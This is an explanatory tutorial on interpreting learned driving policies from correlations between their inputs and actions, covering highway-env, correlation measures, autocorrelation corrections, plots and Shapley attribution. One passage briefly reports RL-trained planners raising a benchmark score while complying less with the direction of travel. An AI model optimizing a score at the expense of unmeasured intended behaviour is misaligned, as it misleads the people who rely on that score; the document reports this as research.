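# Interpreting learned driving policies from correlations between their inputs and actions

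## What does a learned driving policy take in and put out?

A driving policy is a function that turns a description of the traffic around a vehicle into a driving decision, such as a steering angle, an acceleration or a lane change. Engineers can write this function by hand or let a computer find one by trial and error in simulated traffic, a method called reinforcement learning. Learned policies now drive well in simulation, but they come without a written rule. Their developers have a neural network, which is a long list of numbers called weights, and recordings of what the vehicle did.

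One way to study the missing rule is to run the policy through many simulated drives, record its inputs and actions at every moment, and measure which inputs rise and fall together with which actions. These measures, called input-action correlations, take little compute and require no access to the inside of the network. They are also easy to read too much into, and much of the difficulty in interpreting them comes from what the inputs and actions are.

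### Learning by trial and error

Highway-env is a small open-source simulator that illustrates the parts of reinforcement learning simply. Edouard Leurent released it in 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms' *highwayenv*, and the nonprofit Farama Foundation now hosts it. In its basic task, the policy drives one vehicle, called the ego vehicle, along a four-lane highway with 50 others. At each time step, the policy receives an observation, which is the set of numbers or images that describe the scene, and returns an action. The simulator then moves all the vehicles, computes a reward and produces the next observation. With the default settings in Farama Foundation's *Highway*, one complete drive, called an episode, lasts up to 40 seconds and the policy decides once per second, so it makes at most 40 decisions per episode.

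The reward is where the designers state what they want. In most highway-env tasks it has two terms:

R = a × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b × collision

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, "collision" is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise, and a and b are weights. With the highway task's speed range of 20 to 30 m/s, a vehicle at 25 m/s gets half of the speed term. The highway task also gives a small reward for keeping right. The formula deliberately has no term for following distance. Farama Foundation's *Rewards* explains that a safe gap should emerge from learning, because the vehicle in front could brake at any time and a policy that leaves room will crash less.

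That expectation depends on the value of a situation, which is the total reward the policy can expect from then on, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Value is calculated as the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number just below 1. Tailgating at 30 m/s brings a high reward this second but has a low value. Training searches for a policy whose actions lead to high value.

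Most of the driving studies use one of a few training methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate the value of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an actor, which outputs probabilities over actions, and a critic, which estimates value. After each batch of new driving, PPO makes the actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate more likely, but limits the size of each change. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also has an actor and a critic, but it learns from stored older experience as well and adds a bonus for keeping the actions varied. In imitation learning, the network copies recorded drivers and may never receive a reward.

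### What goes in

The simplest observation is a table with one row per vehicle. Farama Foundation's *Observations* gives the example below, where x runs along the road, y runs across it, and vx and vy are the speeds in those directions. The last column shows each row after the simulator divides positions by 100 m and speeds by 20 m/s, and expresses the other vehicles relative to the ego vehicle.

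| Vehicle | x (m) | y (m) | vx (m/s) | vy (m/s) | As the policy can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 5.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 0 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.75, 0 |
| Vehicle 1 | −10.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 0 | −0.15, 0, −0.15, 0 |
| Vehicle 2 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 13.5 | 0 | 0.08, 0.04, −0.075, 0 |
| Vehicle 3 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 0.5 | 0.172, 0.065, 0.15, 0.025 |

Vehicle 1 is 15 m behind the ego vehicle, in line with it and 3 m/s slower. Each number in the table is an input, so this observation has 16 inputs. The simulator's default observation has 25, from five vehicles with five features each.

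What a correlation with one of these inputs can mean depends on how the inputs are laid out. In relative coordinates, the distance to vehicle 2 is a single input, but in absolute coordinates the network has to subtract one x from another to get it. The simulator also sorts the rows by default, so "vehicle 2" is whichever car is currently second in the order, and its input values can jump when two cars swap places in the order. If there are too few vehicles, the simulator fills the spare rows with zeros, and a fifth feature called "presence" distinguishes an empty row from a real vehicle at zero offset.

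Larger simulators replace the table with a set of scene elements. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained a policy with PPO on recorded street layouts. Its observation contains the ego vehicle's own state and goal, the relative positions and speeds of other road users within 50 m, and up to 200 points of road geometry. Networks for such sets typically pass each element through the same small encoder, then combine the resulting vectors regardless of order, often by keeping only the largest value in each position. When the largest values are kept, a car whose vector supplies none of them has no effect on the action at that moment, even if it is nearby.

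Camera images are the third common kind of input. Highway-env can supply a stack of four greyscale frames of 128 by 64 pixels. That gives the policy 32,768 inputs, none of which represents a vehicle or a distance. Images are also closer to the information a real car has than tables of exact speeds and positions are. For this reason, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained Alberti, the policy in *Pictura*, on rendered camera views from the start.

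### What comes out

A driving policy outputs either discrete manoeuvres or continuous controls. The highway task has five manoeuvres: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, go faster, go slower, or do nothing. According to the Farama Foundation's *Actions*, these choices only set a target lane and a target speed, and hand-written controllers then work the throttle and steering. Only the choice of manoeuvre is learned, so correlating inputs with the vehicle's actual acceleration measures the controllers as well as the policy. With continuous control, the policy sets the throttle and steering itself, by default within ±5 m/s² and ±45 degrees.

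Many recent policies are in between and choose from a grid of control values. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy that outputs a probability for each of 91 actions, which are the combinations of 7 accelerations and 13 steering angles. An analyst computing correlations could then define "the action" as the acceleration the vehicle got, the average acceleration under the probabilities, or the probability of braking.

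### The scale of current training

Learning to drive by trial and error takes far more experience than anyone could gather on real roads. Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) say in *GPUDrive* that it takes billions of steps, and they built a simulator that produces more than a million per second. Since then, the dominant method has been self-play, in which one shared policy drives every vehicle in the scene and so learns among copies of itself.

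The policy from Cornelisse and colleagues is small, with about 50,000 weights. After a day of training on one graphics processor (GPU), it reached 99.8% of its goals on 10,000 traffic scenes that were not in its training data. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger policy, with six million weights, trained with PPO in Apple's Gigaflow simulator. It drove 1.6 billion simulated km, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, in over a trillion steps. Training took under ten days on a single machine with eight GPUs and cost under $8,000, based on the paper's quoted price of less than $5 per million km. University groups work on a smaller scale. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) gave one small network 630 years of simulated driving.

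*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) raised the speed again, to 1.3 million agent-steps per second on one GPU and 2.8 million on eight. On eight GPUs, a billion steps take about six minutes. Its planner has roughly 3.5 million weights and was trained without human demonstrations. It scored 94.19 on a standard test from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded city driving, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow.

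This speed makes it easier to correlate inputs with actions, since a recorded run of a policy (a rollout) takes almost no time and an analyst can collect millions of decisions. It also makes the analysis more pressing. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work well among copies of the policy but are incompatible with people. A policy that has never encountered a human driver may therefore slow down for different reasons than a human would.

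### Why neither the weights nor the score will do

The weights contain the policy's whole rule, but they are hard to interpret. There are many of them, with more than a million between two layers of 1,024 units, the width in TerraZero's network. A more serious problem is that a single weight has no meaning of its own. Shuffling the units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves the policy exactly the same. Also, in most networks a unit passes on a signal only when the sum of its inputs crosses a threshold, so a weight that decides the action in one scene can contribute nothing in the next. Hand-written car-following models, by contrast, have only a handful of parameters, each with a name, such as desired gap or maximum braking rate.

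A policy's rules can't be inferred from its driving score alone, because policies with different rules can earn similar scores. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested several agents in the simulator CARLA, whose driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. They narrowed the gap between two parked cars in steps until no vehicle could fit through. The learned agents TFv6 and BridgeDrive had similar average driving scores over all widths, 64.3 and 62.7, but at the blocked widths TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs and BridgeDrive hit the parked cars in all 12. Another agent, SimLingo, also never stopped at the blocked widths, and it averaged 52.2 there, compared with 37.8 to 40.6 for the agents that always stopped.

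A score also doesn't measure behavior its designers left out. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as much as a collision, while nuPlan doesn't penalize it at all. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examines a widely used planning score that gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. Two versions of the planner ReCogDrive trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than their imitation-trained counterparts but complied less with the direction of travel. Another system, NoRD, improved on its score and most of the other measures, so reinforcement learning risks such a decline but doesn't always lead to one.

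In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) took an imitation-trained planner and replaced its current camera images with stored memories of earlier drives past the same spot. The planner still received the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command, but had no view of the traffic around it. Its score on NAVSIM, a benchmark for four-second driving plans, fell only from 93.7 to 91.1. The drop was small partly because the planner drove more cautiously. Scores fell much more on two benchmarks with longer, interactive driving. The NAVSIM result alone shows that a high score does not identify the information a planner used to achieve it.

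### A policy with a known rule

It helps to have one policy whose rule is in plain view. Suppose a vehicle follows another in a single lane, and its policy is

acceleration = 0.2 × gap error + 0.5 × relative speed

with acceleration in m/s². The gap error is the actual gap minus the desired gap, in metres, so it is positive when the ego vehicle has fallen too far back. The relative speed is the lead vehicle's speed minus the ego vehicle's, in m/s, and is negative when the ego vehicle is closing in. If the gap is 10 m too long and the lead vehicle is 2 m/s slower, the policy accelerates at 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1 m/s².

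In the recorded traffic, the standard deviation (typical distance from the average) is 5 m for the gap error and 2 m/s for the relative speed. The gap term therefore contributes a standard deviation of 0.2 × 5 = 1 m/s² to the acceleration, and the speed term contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 m/s². So the two inputs affect the acceleration equally in this traffic, even though relative speed has the larger coefficient.

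Even for a policy this simple, "what does it respond to?" can mean several things, one of which is "what varies with its action?" The answer to that question depends on the set of rollouts, so it can change with the traffic even if the formula doesn't. For example, if the observation also included the lead vehicle's brake light, the light would tend to come on when the ego vehicle slows, although the formula doesn't use it.

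We can instead ask which inputs the policy, as a function, depends on. Here its output depends only on the gap error and the relative speed, so switching the brake light on by hand would not change the acceleration. Driving is closed loop, meaning that each action changes what the policy observes next, and this makes these dependencies harder to identify from recordings alone. For example, the gap shrinks when the ego vehicle accelerates, so the recorded gap error partly results from earlier accelerations.

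Neither the recordings nor the finished network show why training produced a given dependence. Somebody chose the coefficients 0.2 and 0.5. For a highway-env policy that keeps its distance, the explanation would have to include a reward that has no term for distance, the crashes that followed when the policy drove too close, and how the simulated traffic braked during training.

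## How is the relation between inputs and actions measured and drawn?

An analyst uses recorded rollouts to compute one number measuring the relation between each input and each action. These numbers form a matrix, usually drawn as a heat map, and the analyst checks the striking pairs against scatterplots. Mistakes usually come from how the data were recorded, from using a measure that can't detect the relation, or from treating every time step as independent evidence.

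### Recording rollouts and choosing variables

The weights have to stay fixed during the recording, since otherwise the data mix several policies. Random exploration also affects the data. In *Single-step Options for Adversary Driving*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a DQN to reach the right-hand lane among cars that change lanes without checking for a gap. Near the end of training, when the agent still took 2% of its actions at random, its collision rate was around 4%, compared with 2.1% in testing, a difference they attributed to the random actions. A recording from those training runs would therefore have shown somewhat different driving from one made in testing.

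Each action also has to be paired with the observation from which the policy computed it. A simulator step returns the next observation, so a script can mistakenly pair an action with the observation that followed it. When traffic changes slowly, this error barely alters the coefficients, so it is easy to miss.

The obvious inputs to use are the numbers the policy receives. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behavior of reinforcement-learning agents, uses a highway agent with 25 inputs, laid out like highway-env's default observation. In one observation from shortly before a collision, all five "presence" entries are 1 and all five sideways speeds are 0. If an input kept one value through a whole set of rollouts, its correlation with the actions would be undefined. Its cell in the matrix should then be blank, not zero, because the policy might still respond strongly if that input changed.

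Besides the inputs themselves, analysts often correlate actions with quantities that the network could compute from its inputs. A common one is time-to-collision, the seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present velocity. With a gap of 20 m, it is 10 s if the ego vehicle is closing at 2 m/s and 100 s if it is closing at 0.2 m/s, and it has no finite value if the gap is steady. A few huge values can dominate a correlation, so the inverse, which is 0.1, 0.01 and 0 per second in these cases, works better.

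The action can also be measured in more than one way. The agent in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) has a network output u between −1 and 1, and its acceleration is 9u or 2 m/s², whichever is smaller. Every output above 0.22 therefore gives the same acceleration. Correlating inputs with u instead of the acceleration preserves any variation in u above that point.

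Inputs can also be related to outputs other than actions. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, related traffic features to the errors and uncertainty of a network that predicts where road users will go. The motion of the road user whose path was being predicted had a relatively strong effect on both.

### Measures for numerical actions

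The usual starting point is the Pearson correlation. For an input x and an action a, recorded at n time steps, it is

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(aₜ − ā)²]

where x̄ and ā are the averages. A time step adds to the top line when x and a are both above average or both below, and subtracts from it when they are on opposite sides. The bottom line removes the units, so r always lies between −1 and 1. It reaches those limits only if all the points lie on a sloping straight line.

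If the two inputs to the known car-following rule, acceleration = 0.2 × gap error + 0.5 × relative speed, vary independently with the same standard deviations of 5 m and 2 m/s, each term has a variance of 1. The variances add up to 2, so the acceleration has a standard deviation of 1.41 m/s². The average product of the deviations in gap error and acceleration is 0.2 × 5² = 5, so r = 5 / (5 × 1.41) = 0.71. For relative speed, r = (0.5 × 2²) / (2 × 1.41), which is also 0.71. The two values are equal despite the different coefficients because r reflects each input's share of the variation in acceleration in this traffic, not the response per metre or per m/s. That share is r², which is one half for each input here.

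Noise lowers the correlation even if the rule stays the same. If the policy added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² to its acceleration, both correlations would fall to 0.58. For a policy that samples its actions, recording the probability-weighted average action is therefore often better than recording the sampled one.

Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's r computed on ranks. The smallest value of x becomes 1, the next smallest 2 and so on, and likewise for a. This makes it sensitive to any relation that only rises or only falls, whether straight or curved. Suppose a policy brakes harder as the gap shrinks, with acceleration = −20 / gap. At gaps of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 m, the accelerations are −4, −2, −1, −0.5 and −0.25 m/s². The Spearman correlation is 1 because the order agrees perfectly, but the Pearson correlation is 0.75. A clear difference between the two measures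 is a good reason to look at the scatterplot. Ranks also limit the influence of extreme values, such as a single emergency stop.

Partial correlation measures the straight-line relation that remains between x and a after removing what a third variable z predicts about each of them:

r(x, a given z) = (r_xa − r_xz × r_az) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_az²)]

In the car-following example, r_xz is 0 because the inputs are independent, and the partial correlation of gap error with acceleration, given relative speed, is 0.71 / √(1 − 0.5) = 1. This means that gap error explains all the variation in acceleration that relative speed does not. But the partial correlation would also be 1 if the coefficient of gap error were tiny instead of 0.2, so it is a poor measure of how much an input matters. It is mainly useful when inputs vary together, because an input's ordinary correlation with the action then includes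 part of another input's effect.

All three measures can miss a strong dependence. Consider a policy that brakes in proportion to its distance from the lane centre, on either side:

acceleration = −2 × |offset|

At offsets of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 m from the centre, the policy's accelerations are −2, −1, 0, −1 and −2 m/s². The products of offset and acceleration on the left cancel those on the right, so Pearson's r is 0. Spearman's coefficient is also 0, even though the offset completely determines the acceleration. Both results depend on the data being symmetric. If the vehicle always stayed to the right of the centre, and rightward offsets were counted as positive, the same policy would give −1 on both measures.

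Distance correlation can detect such a relation. It compares every pair of time steps, i and j, and asks whether steps with similar inputs also have similar actions. The analyst lists all the distances |xᵢ − xⱼ|, subtracts the row average and the column average from each and adds back the overall average. This gives a table of numbers Aᵢⱼ. Doing the same with the actions gives Bᵢⱼ, and then

distance correlation = √[ ΣAᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(ΣAᵢⱼ² × ΣBᵢⱼ²) ]

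Distance correlation lies between 0 and 1. For the full distribution behind the data, it is 0 only if the input and action are independent. If the offsets are spread evenly over equal distances on both sides of the lane centre, the lane-centre policy has a distance correlation of exactly 0.5. The value is below 1 because offsets of −1 and 1 m are far apart but lead to the same action. Distance correlation has no sign, and in a small sample it is above zero even for unrelated quantities. The plain calculation is slow for long recordings, since 3,600 steps form about 6.5 million pairs. An advantage is that x can be a group of inputs, such as all the numbers that describe one vehicle.

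Mutual information measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the action. With both sorted into bins, it is

I = Σ p(x, a) × log₂[ p(x, a) / (p(x) p(a)) ]

where p(x, a) is the share of time steps in which x and a fall in a given combination of bins, and p(x) and p(a) are the shares for each alone. The unit is the bit. If the input and action are independent, p(x, a) equals p(x)p(a), every logarithm is 0 and so is the total. For the lane-centre policy, with eight equal bins for the offset and four for the acceleration, the offset's bin always fixes the acceleration's bin. Choosing among four equally likely bins takes 2 bits, so the mutual information is 2 bits.

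Doubling the number of bins for both quantities would give 3 bits, so values are comparable only when the binning is the same. Chance also raises the estimate. For two unrelated quantities with 20 bins each, 3,600 independent samples give about 0.07 bits on average.

The table shows the measures for both policies. The car-following values, except the Pearson and partial correlations, depend on the assumption that the inputs are normally distributed (a bell curve).

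| Measure | Car-following: gap error and acceleration | Lane-centre braking: offset and acceleration | Relations it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.71 | 0 | Straight-line trends |
| Spearman | 0.69 | 0 | Trends that only rise or only fall |
| Partial, given relative speed | 1 | not applicable | Straight-line trends left after removing another variable |
| Distance correlation | 0.66 | 0.5 | Any dependence, given enough data |
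| Mutual information | 0.5 bits, without binning | 2 bits, with 8 and 4 bins | Any dependence, given enough data |

Even mutual information can miss an input if it is computed for one input at a time. Suppose a policy brakes exactly when two on/off inputs differ, and each is on half the time, independently of the other. Knowing one input still leaves a 50% chance of braking, so each input's mutual information with the action is zero, although the two inputs together determine the action.

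### When the action is a choice of manoeuvre

Manoeuvres have no natural order, so if an analyst numbers them 0 to 4 and computes Pearson's coefficient, the result depends on the numbering. It is better to correlate each input with the probability the policy gives to each manoeuvre, which yields one column of the matrix per manoeuvre. These probabilities add up to 1, so an input that raises the probability of slowing down must lower that of at least one other manoeuvre. The input may therefore correlate negatively with "change left" only because it makes slowing down more likely. Probabilities also flatten out near 0 and 1, where Spearman's coefficient is often more informative than Pearson's.

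A DQN outputs estimated values instead of probabilities. Sakib and colleagues give them for four moments of one drive:

| Moment | Accelerate | No action | Decelerate | Switch right | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.851 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.844 | Accelerate |
| 2 | 1.030 | 1.042 | 1.043 | 1.036 | Decelerate |
| 3 | 1.421 | 1.416 | 1.406 | 1.418 | Accelerate |
| 4 | 1.316 | 1.324 | 1.334 | 1.319 | Decelerate |

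All four values rise by more than 0.5 between moments 1 and 3, while the value of the best action is never more than 0.01 above the next best. A correlation between an input and the value of accelerating would therefore mostly reflect how promising the situation is. To study the choice between actions, the analyst should correlate inputs with the differences between the values, for example accelerate minus decelerate.

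The other approach is to sort the time steps by the chosen manoeuvre and compare the average input in each group. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) does this for several groups at once by splitting the input's variation into a part between the group averages and a part within the groups. The share between groups, written η², is the equivalent of r². Suppose a policy chooses "faster", "do nothing" and "slower" equally often, at average gaps of 60, 40 and 20 m, with a standard deviation of 10 m in each group. The variance is 267 between the groups and 100 within them, so η² = 267 / 367 = 0.73.

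ANOVA's test statistic, F, is the between-group variation divided by the within-group variation, each adjusted for the number of groups and samples. A large F means that at least one group average differs from the others, but doesn't identify which one. ANOVA describes the traffic in which the policy chose each manoeuvre, and like Pearson's r, it detects only differences in averages. If a policy braked at large offsets on either side of the lane and held its speed in the middle, the average offset would be zero for both actions, and ANOVA would miss the relation.

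### How much evidence is in an hour of driving?

A car that is 30 m behind another will still be about 30 m behind it a tenth of a second later, so consecutive time steps largely repeat each other. Autocorrelation measures this repetition by correlating a series with a copy of itself shifted by some number of steps, called the lag. Standard significance tests assume that each sample is independent, and *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) calls the ordinary test overconfident for time series. The usual remedy, which the paper traces to the statistician Maurice Bartlett in 1935, is to replace the number of steps with an effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be equally informative.

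For a correlation between two series, a common first-order formula divides n by 1 + 2Σρₖγₖ, where ρₖ and γₖ are the autocorrelations of the two series at lag k. If both fade by a constant factor at each step, this simplifies to

n_eff = n × (1 − ρ₁γ₁) / (1 + ρ₁γ₁)

An hour of driving at one decision per second gives 3,600 steps. If the input and the action both have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95, ρ₁γ₁ is 0.9025, and those steps are equivalent to about 185 independent ones (3,600 × 0.0975 / 1.9025). If the input and action were unrelated, 3,600 independent samples would give a correlation beyond ±0.033 only one time in 20. With 185 samples, that limit widens to about ±0.14. A correlation of 0.1 would therefore be overwhelming evidence of a relation if all 3,600 steps were independent, but with this much autocorrelation it is weak evidence.

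Consecutive samples repeat each other more when the agent decides more often. The agent in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* decides every 0.1 s. In its training traffic, the lead vehicle's speed keeps about 98.7% of its deviation from the average at each step. If the agent's acceleration varied just as slowly, a 500-step episode would contain about seven independent observations. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) explains, for climate data, that a series becomes essentially a single observation as its autocorrelation approaches 1.

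The correction depends on both series, so if either the input or the action is independent from step to step, every product ρₖγₖ is zero and the ordinary test is valid. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) describes a textbook method based on this, prewhitening, which filters one series to leave only the part that its own past doesn't predict. However, the resulting correlation concerns unexpected changes rather than levels.

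*A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), a paper on fluid simulations, gives a different formula for averages, based on a single series' autocorrelation. If that autocorrelation is 0.95, 3,600 steps estimate the series' average only about as precisely as 92 independent steps would, so comparisons of group means may need even more caution than correlations. The framework also removes the start-up phase before applying the formula. Driving simulations have start-up phases too, since the car-following agent began every training episode 120 m behind its leader.

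Many analysts thin the data, for example by keeping only every tenth step. In the hour of driving above, this would leave 360 steps, with an autocorrelation of 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 between consecutive ones. They would carry about as much information as 170 independent steps, so thinning this much loses little. Keeping every 45th step would leave 80 nearly independent samples.

Another check, which avoids the formulas, is to pair the inputs of one episode with the actions of another. This breaks any real link between them but preserves the autocorrelation of each series. Repeating this with many random pairings shows how large a correlation can arise by chance. The check works best when the episodes have the same length and don't share a fixed opening, because a common start-up pattern would create a correlation between unrelated drives.

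Some studies treat time steps as independent samples. In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026) trained a racing policy with PPO and computed Pearson correlations over consecutive steps between the network's internal units and its steering and throttle commands. They describe no correction for autocorrelation. Several of their coefficients exceed 0.9, which would be unlikely to occur by chance for any one pair even with only ten independent samples, where the significance threshold is about 0.63. Moderate coefficients from a short recording would be much less reliable.

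### Time lags and many pairs

An analyst can also correlate the input at time t with the action k steps later, for a range of lags k. This helps when the recorded action is the vehicle's measured acceleration, which may trail the policy's command. A policy without memory uses only the current observation, but its actions still correlate with earlier inputs because those resemble the current ones. In the car-following study, the lead vehicle's speed retains about 88% of its deviation after one second, so a curve of correlation against lag would have a broad, flat top, and the position of its peak would be a poor estimate of reaction time. Actions also commonly correlate with later inputs, partly because the actions change the traffic.

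Some inputs are almost copies of the previous action. The car-following agent receives its own current acceleration, and its reward penalizes abrupt changes in acceleration. Any smooth driving should produce a high correlation between that input and the next acceleration.

Testing many pairs produces false discoveries. With 25 inputs and five manoeuvres there are 125 correlations, and at the usual 5% threshold about six would look significant even if no input were related to any action. Trying 21 different lags for each pair would raise the number of tests to 2,625. In the racing study, the network has two layers of 64 units and two outputs. Comparing the layers with each other and with the outputs gives 4,352 pairs, of which about 218 would look significant by chance.

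The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 125 pairs, each needs p < 0.0004, where p is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two variables were unrelated. With 185 effective samples, this raises the required correlation from 0.14 to about 0.26. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, so it misses fewer real relations. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × its rank / m, and accepts that result and all those before it. It is designed to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results below 5%. Neither method corrects p-values calculated without accounting for autocorrelation.

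Simulated driving data is so easy to generate that statistical significance soon stops being informative. At the same autocorrelation, a million steps are equivalent to about 51,000 independent ones, enough to make a correlation of 0.01 significant. The size of the coefficient and the shape of the relation matter more at that point.

### Reading the plots

A correlation heat map has one row per input and one column per action, with color showing the sign and strength of each coefficient. The color scale should run from −1 to 1, with a neutral color at zero. Plotting software often fits the scale to the data instead, which can make correlations look strong even when the largest is only 0.1. A cell near zero may mean that there is no relation, that the relation is symmetric (such as braking equally for offsets to either side of the lane centre), or that the input hardly varied.

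Large correlation matrices are hard to read, and summaries of them lose information. In *S-RL Toolbox*, Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2018) tested methods that compress a robot's camera images into a few numbers. They correlated those numbers with the true coordinates of the robot and its target, and kept the largest absolute correlation for each coordinate. Two methods had nearly equal averages over the four coordinates, 0.37 and 0.38. The first had captured mainly the target's position (0.41 and 0.66, compared with 0.2 for both robot coordinates), and policies trained on its output earned an average reward of 5.4. The second had captured mainly the robot's position (0.52 and 0.51, compared with 0.24 and 0.23 for the target), and policies trained on its output earned an average of 138.5.

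A scatterplot has one dot per decision, with the input on the horizontal axis and the action on the vertical axis. It shows curves, thresholds and separate clusters, as well as features of the recording. For the 2021 car-following agent, dots would pile up along a horizontal line at 2 m/s², the acceleration limit, and along a vertical line at 200 m, the gap value the agent receives when there is no leader. In a long recording the dots merge into a solid patch, so it helps to make them partly transparent or to color small areas by how many dots they contain.

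Apparent noise in a scatterplot may be the effect of other inputs. The known car-following rule is deterministic, but when its inputs are independent, its accelerations at any given gap error have a standard deviation of 1 m/s². Coloring the dots by relative speed would show parallel bands.

For discrete actions, a box plot shows the distribution of one input for each manoeuvre. The box covers the middle half of the values, and a line marks the median. Whiskers usually extend to the furthest values within 1.5 box lengths, and more distant values are drawn as dots. Boxes that barely overlap suggest that the input separates the manoeuvres well. But a box based on 12 lane changes can look as reliable as one based on 3,000 unless the plot includes the counts. A box can also cover values that never occurred. If a policy changes lanes either 15 m or 60 m behind a slower car, the box may stretch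 from 15 to 60 m.

A response map shows the action as a function of two inputs together. For the known car-following policy it is easy to calculate, with accelerations in m/s²:

| Gap error | Relative speed −4 m/s | −2 m/s | 0 m/s | 2 m/s | 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 m | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 m | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each step to the right adds 1 m/s² in every row, so the response to relative speed is the same at every distance. Learned models are often less regular. *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) fitted a model to recorded human driving, without reinforcement learning, and plotted its accelerations against distance and relative speed. Green points mark acceleration, red points braking, and pale yellow points almost no change in speed. When the lead vehicle was pulling away, the model tended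 to accelerate at any distance. When the gap was closing, it braked less at long distances than at short ones for the same relative speed. Its response to relative speed therefore depended on distance, which a single correlation for each input would not show.

The map has only two axes, but the model has a third input, based on how fast the lead vehicle appears to grow in the driver's view. Wei and colleagues therefore drew a separate map for each pair of inputs. They put the recorded human data beside the model's maps, in the same colors, so readers can check where the data support the model's responses. An evenly filled grid would have included combinations that never occur in traffic.

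A value plot looks similar but shows the network's estimate of how good a situation or action is. Sakib and colleagues plotted the estimated value of switching right while the ego vehicle moved past two cars in the lane to its right. The value was highest when the ego vehicle was about midway between them and low at both ends, where switching would have caused a collision. This pattern is sensible, but it comes from one short stretch of driving and covers only one action. The agent would switch at the peak only if that value exceeded the values of all the other actions.

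*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) made fuller maps by placing the vehicle at many positions in a scene, asking the policy for an action at each, and estimating the value of that action. Values were very low around a car merging into the lane, and higher along a path to the right of some obstacles than along one to the left. Such a map can cover positions the vehicle never reached while driving. The colors at those positions depend on how the networks extrapolate and can't be checked against recorded rollouts.

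## How can a single action be divided among the inputs?

A correlation summarizes many decisions, but after one hard braking, an engineer usually wants to know how much of that braking came from the short gap and how much from the closing speed. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of events or a whole policy. Attribution methods explain a single action by giving each input a share of it, measured against a stated reference.

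Take the car-following policy with the known rule, acceleration = 0.2 × gap error + 0.5 × relative speed, at a moment when the gap error is −5 m and the relative speed is −2 m/s. The ego vehicle is 5 m too close and still closing in, so the policy brakes at −2 m/s². The simplest baseline sets both inputs to zero, which makes the acceleration zero too. Moving the gap error from 0 to −5 m changes the acceleration by 0.2 × (−5) = −1 m/s², and moving the relative speed from 0 to −2 m/s changes it by 0.5 × (−2) = −1 m/s². Each input's share is therefore −1 m/s², and the two shares add up to the full −2 m/s².

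The shares depend on the baseline. In dense traffic where the ego vehicle is usually closing in at 2 m/s, an analyst might choose a gap error of 0 and a relative speed of −2 m/s as the baseline. The baseline action is then −1 m/s², which leaves only −1 m/s² to divide, and all of it goes to the gap error. Both divisions are correct, but the one with the zero baseline explains why the car brakes at all, while the one with the dense-traffic baseline explains why it brakes harder than usual.

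### Shapley values

That division was easy because the policy adds two separate terms. Suppose instead that a policy accelerates at the smaller of two limits, one set by the gap and one by the speed limit:

acceleration = min(g, s)

At this moment g is 1 m/s² and s is 3 m/s², and both have a baseline of 0. Raising either one alone leaves the acceleration at 0. The acceleration reaches 1 m/s² only when both have been raised, so whichever input is raised last appears to account for the whole increase.

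Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a group of players, settle this by averaging over all possible orders. With g first, g contributes 0 and s contributes 1. With s first, it is the other way round. Each input therefore receives 0.5 m/s². For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

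The sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

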